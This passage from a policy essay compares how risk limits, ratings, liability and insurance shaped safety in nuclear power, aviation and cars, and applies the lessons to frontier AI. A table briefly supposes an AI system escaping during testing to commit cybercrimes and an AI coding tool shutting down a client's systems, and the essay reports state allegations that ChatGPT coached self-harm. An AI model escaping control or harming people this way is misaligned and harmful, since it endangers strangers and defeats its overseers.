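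The NRC replied to such criticism in Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. Commissioner George Apostolakis, who started the project, thought comparisons with worldwide accident statistics were oversimplified, and that people who faulted the assessments for not predicting Fukushima had misunderstood the models' purpose. Regulators do need a method that distinguishes between plants, which a world average can't do. However, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* concludes that the industry underestimates the frequency of nuclear accidents costing more than $1bn by about a hundredfold. Poor records make the dispute harder to settle. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency published no historical database of the incidents it rates, so researchers had to build their own from other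 sources.

The calculated risk at Japanese reactors is about a tenth of that at similar American ones. Narukawa and colleagues found that neither the dates of the assessments nor the treatment of flooding inside the plant could explain the difference. After Fukushima, Japan required extra emergency equipment and a separate backup facility at each plant, but an earlier assessment had found that each cut the calculated risk only by about half. Japanese assessors also assume lower failure rates for some components, including certain pumps and emergency generators, sometimes by a factor of ten. Narukawa and colleagues could not work out how much each factor contributed, but they concluded that a low figure reflects the assessors' data and modelling choices and is not a direct measure of safety.

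### Passive cooling and what it cost

Designers have nevertheless used these calculations to make reactors safer. Most older plants need electric pumps to cool the core after a shutdown, so a long power cut can cause a meltdown. In the AP1000 reactor, water stored inside the containment building flows into the core by gravity, so emergency cooling needs no mains electricity or diesel generators and depends much less on the operators.

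Westinghouse used risk assessment from the start of the AP1000's design. Its engineers modelled the plant, looked for the largest contributors to risk, estimated how much each possible change would reduce it, and repeated the process. For example, leaks from the main coolant pumps' seals are a leading cause of core damage in calculations for older plants, so the AP1000 uses pumps without such seals. Its calculated core-damage frequency is about 1/400 of the NRC's benchmark.

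The benchmark alone can't explain that improvement, because a far less safe reactor would have met it. The NRC had announced that it expected new designs to be safer than old ones, and electricity companies wanted more protection for their own sake. The companies had set an "investment protection goal" of one core-damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years. A meltdown that hurts nobody outside the plant still destroys an asset worth billions, as happened at Three Mile Island. The NRC welcomed the industry's target but promised not to turn it into a requirement. That reassured designers that a safer reactor would not lead to a stricter rule. In economic models, that kind of ratcheting discourages research.

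Passive cooling was also supposed to save money. Westinghouse advertised about half as many safety valves as in a conventional plant and a third fewer pumps. *Severe Accidents*, the NRC staff's review of the AP1000, says that dealing with severe accidents at the design stage costs much less than modifying a finished plant. Westinghouse seemed to have found a design that was both safer and cheaper, as advocates of a risk limit would expect.

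The AP1000 turned out to be expensive to build in the United States. The NRC's staff began reviewing the design in March 2002, according to the NRC's *Issued Design Certification*, but the first two American AP1000s, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, did not start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024. They were about seven years late, and their cost rose from around $14bn to more than $30bn. The owners of two more in South Carolina had spent about $9bn on them before abandoning them in 2017, the year Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy.

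#### Did the rules stop construction?

Critics of the NRC blame regulation for such costs. American reactors became much more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s, when the government repeatedly changed its requirements while plants were under construction. After Three Mile Island, some owners had to redesign systems already installed. High interest rates at the time made delays of several years ruinous. The critics add that each extra requirement looked reasonable by itself, but no official was accountable for their combined cost.

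But the decline began before the accident. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Many utilities had also managed construction badly. In 2020, MIT engineers found that most of the rise in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision. That does not settle the argument, because regulation caused some of this extra work.

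Vogtle is a better test because the NRC had approved the standard design before the main construction began. A 2009 rule on aircraft impacts forced Westinghouse to strengthen the outer building, but the project's largest problems included incomplete construction drawings, badly made modules, and a workforce and suppliers with little recent experience of building reactors. China also finished its first AP1000s years late, but at a much lower cost. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of America's earlier cost increases and a smaller part of Vogtle's.

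The expensive requirements were mostly about equipment, paperwork and construction methods, so this history doesn't show that a numerical limit makes reactors unaffordable. But it does show that a company can invent a safer design, pass the regulator's review and still lose a fortune on it. Tegmark's prize for the first company to meet the limit therefore depends on whether customers can afford what it sells.

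#### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, propose rewritten regulations by February 2026 and finish them by November 2026. The work had such high priority that the NRC continued it when a lapse in government funding suspended normal operations.

The order asks the NRC to reconsider the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and to consider fixed limits instead. An open-ended duty like this has the same drawback as ratcheting. If an engineer finds a cheaper way to reduce doses, further reductions become reasonable, and the plant may have to spend the savings on them. A fixed limit would let the plant keep the money.

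However, the order reduces the role of the advisory committee that first proposed the safety goals, directing it to concentrate on new or unusual questions. Under a fixed limit, an operator gains more from a cheaper reactor but also from an optimistic assessment, so independent reviewers become more important.

The NRC had already started moving towards numerical risk targets for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. Under a method it endorsed in 2020, a designer can add up the risk from every accident sequence. The total should give an average person living nearby less than a one in two million chance of early death each year. The designer chooses the equipment, so this is closer to a performance standard than the rules for older plants are. But new kinds of reactor have the least operating experience, so their designers have less evidence for the failure rates used in the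 calculation.

### How aviation matches failures to probabilities

Aircraft makers begin by asking how bad each possible failure would be. FAA guidance then sets a maximum frequency for each class:

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest acceptable frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million |
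| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The class assigned to a failure matters at least as much as the calculation that follows. Moving a failure from catastrophic to major makes the target 10,000 times looser. It also exempts the failure from a separate rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

The frequency limits do not apply to mistakes in software. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, contains no guidance on predicting reliability from the way a program was developed, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Instead, developers must follow a process of reviews and tests that is more demanding when a failure would be more serious.

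### Two engines across the ocean

In long flights over water, a risk target has worked much as its advocates hope. For decades, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. This made many ocean crossings longer or impossible for twins, so airlines used aircraft with three or four engines. Regulators had written the rule for piston engines, and jet engines were far more reliable. In 1985 the FAA began to let twins fly up to two hours from an airport if their engines had a good enough reliability record, and in 1988 it extended the limit to three hours.

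For three-hour flights, the guideline was no more than one engine shutdown in 50,000 engine hours. Call that rate r, and let the aircraft be T hours from an airport. Either engine may fail first, and the other must then keep running until the aircraft lands, so the chance of losing both is about

2 × r × (r × T)

per flight hour. With T at three hours, that is 2.4 in a billion. The true figure is lower, because an aircraft spends only part of its flight that far from land. Making engines ten times as reliable reduces the risk a hundredfold, and many modern engines have done at least that well.

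Single-engine failures, unlike the loss of both engines, are common enough to count. By the rule of three, 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown would show that a fleet meets the guideline. Fifty twin-engine jets, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulate that in less than five months. If a manufacturer exaggerated its engines' reliability, this would soon be discovered, and the FAA could withdraw its permission.

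Meeting the target was also worth a lot of money. Two large engines cost less to buy, fuel and maintain than three or four smaller ones. Boeing tested the 777 and its engines so thoroughly that when the aircraft entered service in 1995, the FAA approved it to fly routes up to three hours from a diversion airport on one engine, without the usual period of proving flights. Airbus had promoted its four-engine A340 as the better aircraft for long routes over water, but airlines increasingly chose twin-engine aircraft, and Airbus ended the A340 programme in 2011.

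The formula still assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, which lost all power near Miami before the crew restarted one. In 2001 a twin-engine Air Transat Airbus lost both engines after a fuel leak over the Atlantic and glided to the Azores. Nobody died in either case. The rules for long flights now discourage having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines. Records of single-engine failures would not have shown the need for this precaution.

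### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft the following July. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design, but quickly decided to put new engines on the 737 instead.

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. At steep angles, this placement tended to push the nose up. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed that the angle was too steep. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training.

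Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. Its simulator tests did not reproduce the false warnings that a broken sensor would also set off in the cockpit. In one 2012 test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful and let it act at low speed, but kept its assumption about how pilots would respond.

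The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule on single faults would have prohibited that design. Comparing the two sensors, as the repaired software now does, needed no new technology and was a cheap way to meet the stricter limit, but the milder class did not require it.

The FAA could have challenged the classification, but it lets approved employees of a manufacturer do much of its certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA could not do all this work itself, and Boeing's employees know the aircraft best, but their employer gains from a quick approval. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest, because the factories chose and paid them. Boeing did not fully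 explain the more powerful MCAS to the officials who decided on pilot training, and asked them to leave MCAS out of the manual.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way. The two crashes killed 346 people and occurred within roughly the fleet's first million flight hours, a rate more than 1,000 times the permitted frequency of a catastrophic failure.

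Competition with Airbus made Boeing rush the 737 MAX and gave it a commercial reason to avoid extra pilot training. Both pressures made a favourable assumption about safety more attractive, though they didn't force Boeing to rely on one sensor. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months or more, and Boeing lost more than $20bn, including a $2.5bn settlement of a criminal fraud charge, which was far more than it had saved. The prospect of such a loss deters only managers who realise that their assumption may be wrong. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

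### What a calculated limit rewards

The two emergency pumps show how a calculation can influence a company's spending. Both pumps fail together about once in 20,000 attempts, almost always from a shared cause. Adding a third identical pump would lower the calculated failure rate by only about 2%, because the shared cause would disable that pump too. If the company's analysts persuaded the regulator that shared causes account for one failure in 100 instead of one in 20, the calculated rate would fall by almost 80% without any change to the plant.

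The analysts may be right, in which case the company has saved money on a pump it did not need. Better modelling can also lead to better equipment. It might show the designers that they should add a second pump of a different type in another room, much as Westinghouse's assessments led its engineers to avoid vulnerable parts. But a regulator who looks only at the final number can't tell whether the company improved the plant or just the analysis. Companies under competitive pressure will tend to choose the cheaper option, which is usually to change the analysis.

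Experience can expose a false assumption if the events are frequent enough. Airlines soon learned whether an engine was as reliable as its maker had promised, but confirming the AP1000 reactor's calculated core-damage frequency would take more than 12 million reactor-years without an accident. The calculation also relies on standby equipment outside the main safety systems. If five of these standby systems were unavailable at once, the calculated frequency would be 31 times higher, though still well below the NRC's benchmark.

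Because the calculated risk may be wrong, regulators add rules that apply whatever the calculation shows. The NRC expects a reactor to have a strong containment building even if its core is very unlikely to melt, and the FAA requires designs in which no single fault can cause a catastrophe. These rules protect the public, but they also restrict the company's choice of method, which was supposed to make safety cheaper. The burden can be greatest for unfamiliar designs. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers gain confidence by making small changes to products that have already worked well, so a radically different machine may be safer and still have the weakest evidence of safety.

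Long-distance flying suggests a partial way round this problem. The regulator can set limits on smaller failures that can lead to the disaster, such as engine shutdowns, and let companies choose how to meet them. Companies then have a measurable target to compete on. This works only if the regulator knows which small failures matter, and it doesn't protect against causes that bypass them, such as a fuel leak that stops two healthy engines.

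## Markets where safety must sell itself: cars, airlines, liability and insurance

Before the 1968 model year, American carmakers faced no federal standard for protecting people in a crash. A manufacturer that made its cars safer had to hope buyers would pay for it. Ford made the first big attempt to sell safety, on its 1956 models. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash. Dashboard padding cost $16 extra, or $25 with seat belts. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to nearly $22m and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

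In January 1956, with Chevrolet ahead in sales, Ford's management ordered its publicists to go back to promoting styling and performance. Much of the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note from The Henry Ford museum on one of the advertisements, also says the safety campaign did not increase sales.

Ronan disputes this. Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while the whole market shrank. About 11% of buyers ordered belts and 45% ordered padding, compared with the 4% who had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, and it could not keep its dealers stocked.

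These figures show that many buyers wanted safety, but not that selling it was profitable. Ford kept its market share with a much larger advertising budget. It also changed the message halfway through the season, so the annual sales figures cover two campaigns. Ronan relies partly on Ralph Nader, the industry's best-known critic, for the claim that General Motors (GM) pressed Ford to stop. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love*, people still debate Ford's reasons.

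If GM did press Ford, it had reason to, because it sold half the cars in the country and so had the most to lose if talk of crashes put people off driving. But GM also had to respond to Ford. Although its engineers had dismissed seat belts, by late autumn 1955 it was offering them as an option.

When Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tried 39 brands of seat belt in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. The carmakers' trade association had helped to block a proposed national standard. Buyers could not judge a belt's strength by looking at it, so makers of strong belts had trouble charging more for them, like sellers of good used cars in Akerlof's model.

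GM sold airbags from 1974 to 1976 as an option on some large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs. It had prepared to make 100,000 a year but sold about 10,000 in total. GM blamed weak demand, and its critics blamed dealers who hardly tried to sell them. By 1990 the government required either airbags or belts that fastened automatically. Chrysler chose driver's-side airbags for all its American-built cars and advertised them heavily, although automatic belts were cheaper. Some buyers evidently would pay for safety by then, but it took a further law to put airbags in every new car by the late 1990s.

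### Crash ratings and the side nobody tested

Competition over safety became much stronger once buyers could compare cars. The government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, started its own ratings in the 1990s, though a bad rating has no legal consequences. Insurers save money when crashes do less harm, and a few large companies can organise testing far more easily than millions of drivers can.

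By 2012 almost every model was earning the top rating in IIHS's main frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that the institute added a harder test because people were still dying in frontal crashes. In the "small overlap" test, only the outer 25% of the front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier at 40 miles per hour. The impact misses the main structures that protect people in other frontal crashes. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested, only three were rated acceptable or better, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2012). The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 earned the lowest rating.

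Within two years, 13 carmakers had responded by redesigning models, as Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues found in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (2014). Some strengthened the cabin, some made the fenders absorb energy, and others added parts that push the car sideways, away from the obstacle. By mid-2016 the 13 companies had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The test worked much like a performance standard, although carmakers didn't have to pass it.

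However, many of the improvements were only on the side that IIHS tested. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with top ratings for protecting the driver and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a top rating there. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the Toyota RAV4's cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side.

IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, so this was not simply cheating. But two of the same SUVs, including the RAV4, did well on both sides in the older 40% test. IIHS pointed out that countries where people drive on the left run the 40% test on the opposite side, so a car sold worldwide has to pass on both. No other organisation ran the small overlap test. In 2017 IIHS started rating the passenger's side as well, as The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws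 Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported.

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, checked whether the ratings matched drivers' risk of death in real crashes. They compared drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, allowing for age, sex, the number of vehicles involved, and the type and weight of the car.

| Rating in the small overlap test | Driver's risk of death in a frontal crash, compared with a poor-rated car |
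|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower (not statistically significant) |

These results suggest that carmakers improved real protection as well as their scores. But IIHS was evaluating its own test, and cars with good ratings may also be newer or have better airbags or brakes. Deaths were already falling before the test existed. IIHS's *Improved vehicle designs bring down death rates* (2015) found that the chance of dying in a recent model had dropped by more than a third in three years, based on 2011 models. The small overlap test probably saved lives, but it can explain only a modest part of the long decline in deaths.

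### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines must follow the regulator's rules on maintenance and training, but they can choose to do more. If extra safety reliably paid for itself, an airline would have good reason to spend on it even in a bad year. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) examined 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that they tended to have more accidents and minor incidents after less profitable years. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample.

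Later work mostly supports a link between airlines' finances and safety, though not always a simple one. Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial Health and Airline Safety*, used credit ratings instead of profits and found that financially weaker airlines had more mishaps. Madsen (2013), in *Perils and Profits*, found that safety was worst when an airline's profits were close to its target, and better when they were far above or below it. Managers just short of a target may be especially tempted to postpone maintenance.

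None of these studies proves that a shortage of money causes accidents, since bad management could cause both. But the market's response to crashes suggests why airlines might economise on safety. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that a serious crash cost an airline only about 1% of its stock-market value on average, far less than the harm it did. The paper also found little sign that passengers avoided the airline afterwards, at least before 1978.

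In 1978 the US Congress voted to end most controls on airline fares and routes, and airlines began to compete much harder. The accident rate continued to fall, though many people had expected safety to suffer. Because the safety rules had stayed in force, this case shows that safety can improve under fierce price competition when a regulator enforces minimum standards, but it can't show what would have happened without the regulator.

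### Liability and invention

Courts can also make safety profitable by making companies pay for the harm their products do. The threat of lawsuits gives companies more reason to invent safer designs, but it also makes any new product riskier to launch, because nobody yet knows all its faults.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. Higher costs went with more research and more new products, except at very high cost levels, where the relationship reversed. At the average cost in their sample, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if victims were suing over dangerous designs. The comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive,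 because industries that attract many lawsuits differ from others in many ways.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, describes a clearer case of liability going too far. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with a material containing Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon for a few cents per implant. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent far more on its defence than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

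Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices, while patenting of plastics by the suppliers of implant materials hardly changed. In 1998 Congress gave these suppliers more protection from liability suits.

A company that supplies an AI model to thousands of small businesses could also become the only defendant able to pay. It would be less likely than DuPont to leave the market, because implants were a trivial part of DuPont's sales. But it might refuse to supply its model for risky uses such as medicine. That refusal could prevent some accidents and some valuable inventions.

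In 2009, American newspapers reported that hospital scanners had given patients excessive radiation. Galasso and Luo also studied this case, and found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) that manufacturers then developed more technology to reduce the dose and brought more new products to market. The accidents had shown the danger to the hospitals that bought the scanners, and lower doses became a selling point.

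### When insurers make their clients safer

Insurance can make a company more or less careful. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1bn, and can halve that chance by spending $3m a year. Without insurance, the precaution saves an expected $5m a year, so it is worth taking. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, the precaution saves the company nothing. Economists call this loss of incentive "moral hazard". The incentive returns if the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium by $5m.

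In that example, insurance at best restores the care the firm would have taken anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out when insurers can do better. Something must first be making the firm too careless, such as a race for customers, overconfident managers or a lack of money to pay damages. The insurer must then be able and willing to correct it. Several things help:

- The insurer can observe how careful its client is, and can charge more or refuse cover if the client takes too many risks.
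- It bears enough of the loss to make inspections and safety research worthwhile.
- It has a large enough share of the market to benefit from that research without rivals copying it for free.
- The client can't avoid the insurer by going uninsured or choosing a laxer one.

Insurers do not always meet these conditions. Some have set premiums too low in order to win customers, or have encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information that could help a victim in court.

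The paper cites an encouraging example from oil and gas drilling in Texas. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a rule that required drillers to have financial backing, which made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small firms then did much less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, so total output hardly changed. This result may not carry over to AI, because leaking wells are a familiar problem that insurers can inspect.

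For frontier AI, the paper recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes only, ideally from a single specialist insurer that the main developers own together. The paper also recommends prohibiting developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Cristian Trout, the paper's author, works for an AI insurance company, although the company did not fund the research.

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20bn of such insurance, which is small compared with the possible harm. In the earlier example, a firm with $20bn of assets would not spend $300m to halve a 1% chance of a $100bn accident, because the measure was worth only $100m to it. A compulsory $20bn policy with a premium based on risk would increase that to $200m, which is still less than the measure's $300m cost.

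Trout does not think lack of money is the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. If that is right, a somewhat higher premium is unlikely to slow them down. An insurer would have more power if it refused cover, which would stop a company from operating if the law made insurance compulsory. The insurer would then be a private regulator, and would have to decide how much risk was too much.

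#### Cover and exclusions in 2026

Many insurers spent 2026 trying to avoid AI risks. In July, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability insurance, and most clients hadn't checked whether they were still covered, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*.

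Other policies did not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that this was true of most insurers and could lead to disputes over claims. Neither approach does much to improve safety. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect its clients' systems, and one that has not considered the risk is unlikely to offer a discount for careful use. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that the government should help build a proper market for AI insurance, mainly because businesses may hesitate to use AI they can't insure.

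Munich Re, a large German insurer, has for years sold specialist cover that pays out if an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. An insurer can price such cover by testing, for example, how often a system misreads invoices.

It can't do the same for a catastrophe. Anthropic told potential investors in October 2026 that its insurance might not cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that perhaps no single insurer could (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list many unlikely dangers in documents for investors to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects a disaster. But its insurance has already fallen short in a more ordinary case, when it did not fully pay for the company's $1.5bn copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster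 could be too big*).

#### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might be able to bear the risk of an AI disaster if insurers cannot. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the AI developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Developers that scored better on an independent index of safety practices would pay less.

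The parties to the bond must agree in advance what counts as a disaster. The bond could pay out when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could instead pay out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of computing power, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. It could also pay out when losses across the industry reach a certain total. That avoids arguments over blame, but careful developers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

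The proposal assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14%, enough to cover that loss plus four to six times as much again. If five developers each paid $10m a year, their payments could support a fund of roughly $350m to $500m.

Under this formula, a developer that halved its risk would save about $5m a year. That would hardly affect the plans of leading developers, which according to the proposal already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A $500m fund would also cover only 0.5% of a $100bn accident. AI Frontiers expects that the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory. Each developer would then save closer to $50m.

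According to the proposal, the bonds' price would be useful information, and a lack of buyers might mean that the danger was greater than developers assumed. But investors might also stay away because they could not estimate the risk, or because an AI disaster would reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time. The safety index would have to measure the chance of a catastrophe, and inspectors enforcing a risk limit would face the same difficulty.

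### Eight states against OpenAI

Lawsuits over chatbots are an early test of whether AI companies will have to pay for harm to their users. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University and harm to children, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits accusing the company of breaking consumer protection laws, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others.

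OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. No court had decided the states' claims by early December.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Unlike compensation, that restriction would require the company to demonstrate safety before proceeding, as a risk limit would, although the demand as reported includes no number.

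The sums could be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18bn settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. It also promised to add safety measures, then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI likewise says it wants policies for the whole industry. As with Whirlpool and its refrigerators, a company that spends more on safety is better off if its rivals have to do the same.

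Even a large settlement will improve safety only if the amount a company expects to pay depends on how much harm it does. Consumer protection laws mainly punish deception, so a company might reduce its legal risk by publishing clearer warnings without changing the product. These harms are also relatively easy to investigate, because the victims are mostly ChatGPT's own users and their conversations leave a written record. If somebody used several AI systems to plan an attack, the victims would find it much harder to show which company was responsible.

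### Which harms get a price

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sorts accidents by who suffers and by how large and rare they are. The examples in the table come from the paper, except for the copyright case. The right-hand column is an assessment of how well each harm turns into a cost for the developer.

| Harm | Who suffers | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives bad advice | Its user | Partly, through lost customers and lawsuits |
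| A developer uses pirated books for training | Authors | Yes, once they can prove it in court |
| An AI coding tool shuts down a client's systems | The client and its customers | Partly, depending on contracts and insurance |
| An AI system escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Strangers | Probably only a small share, and only afterwards |

The copyright case shows that a company can end up paying for harm to outsiders. Authors could identify their books, the law gave each of them a claim, and lawyers could combine the claims into one case worth $1.5bn. Most people who might suffer in a future AI catastrophe have no claim, because they haven't been harmed yet.

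Publishing more information helps most when the buyer is the person at risk. Car buyers favour cars with good crash ratings because those cars protect their own families, but they have less reason to pay for pedestrian safety. IIHS researchers reported in 2023 that pedestrians hit by vehicles with tall bonnets were about 45% more likely to die than those hit by low cars with sloping fronts. American buyers had been moving to taller vehicles for years. Annual pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, though vehicle design is only one of several likely causes.

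IIHS has begun to reward cars that brake automatically for pedestrians, so ratings can help protect people outside the car. But since 2005, Europe and Japan have set legal limits on how badly a new car may injure a pedestrian's head in a simulated impact, rather than leaving the shape of the front end to buyers. American regulators did not propose a similar standard until 2024.

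## What AI developers have done without a numerical limit

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and the European Union, require the largest developers to manage extreme risks. They state how much computing power brings a model under the rules and how soon a company must report an accident, but none sets a maximum probability of harm or any other limit like the European and Japanese ones on pedestrian injuries.

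California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack. A risk limit would also set a maximum probability for such an incident, which SB 53 does not. The law requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it will address that risk. The developer chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

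New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that prohibition.

The European rules come closest to a risk limit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one accepted way of doing so. A company that signs the code must define measurable tiers of risk, state which tiers it would accept, and hold back a model whose risk is higher than that. But the company chooses the tiers, usually by describing what a model can do, and need not estimate the probability of harm. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on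 safety and security.

| Law | Developers covered | Who chooses the acceptable risk | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Revenue above $500m a year and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Much the same companies | The developer | $1m, or $3m for a repeat violation |
| AI Act, European Union | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ operations | The developer, subject to challenge by the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

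California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that promised to keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million would risk a fine if experts later put it at one in 100,000. Prosecutors would find it much harder to act against one that had promised "appropriate" safeguards. The $1m fine is also less than a millionth of the valuation of about $1.4 trillion at which OpenAI was seeking investment in September, as reported by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A European fine could hurt more, since a company with $50bn of revenue could owe $1.5bn. California is still working out how to apply its law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to affect AI governance around the world.

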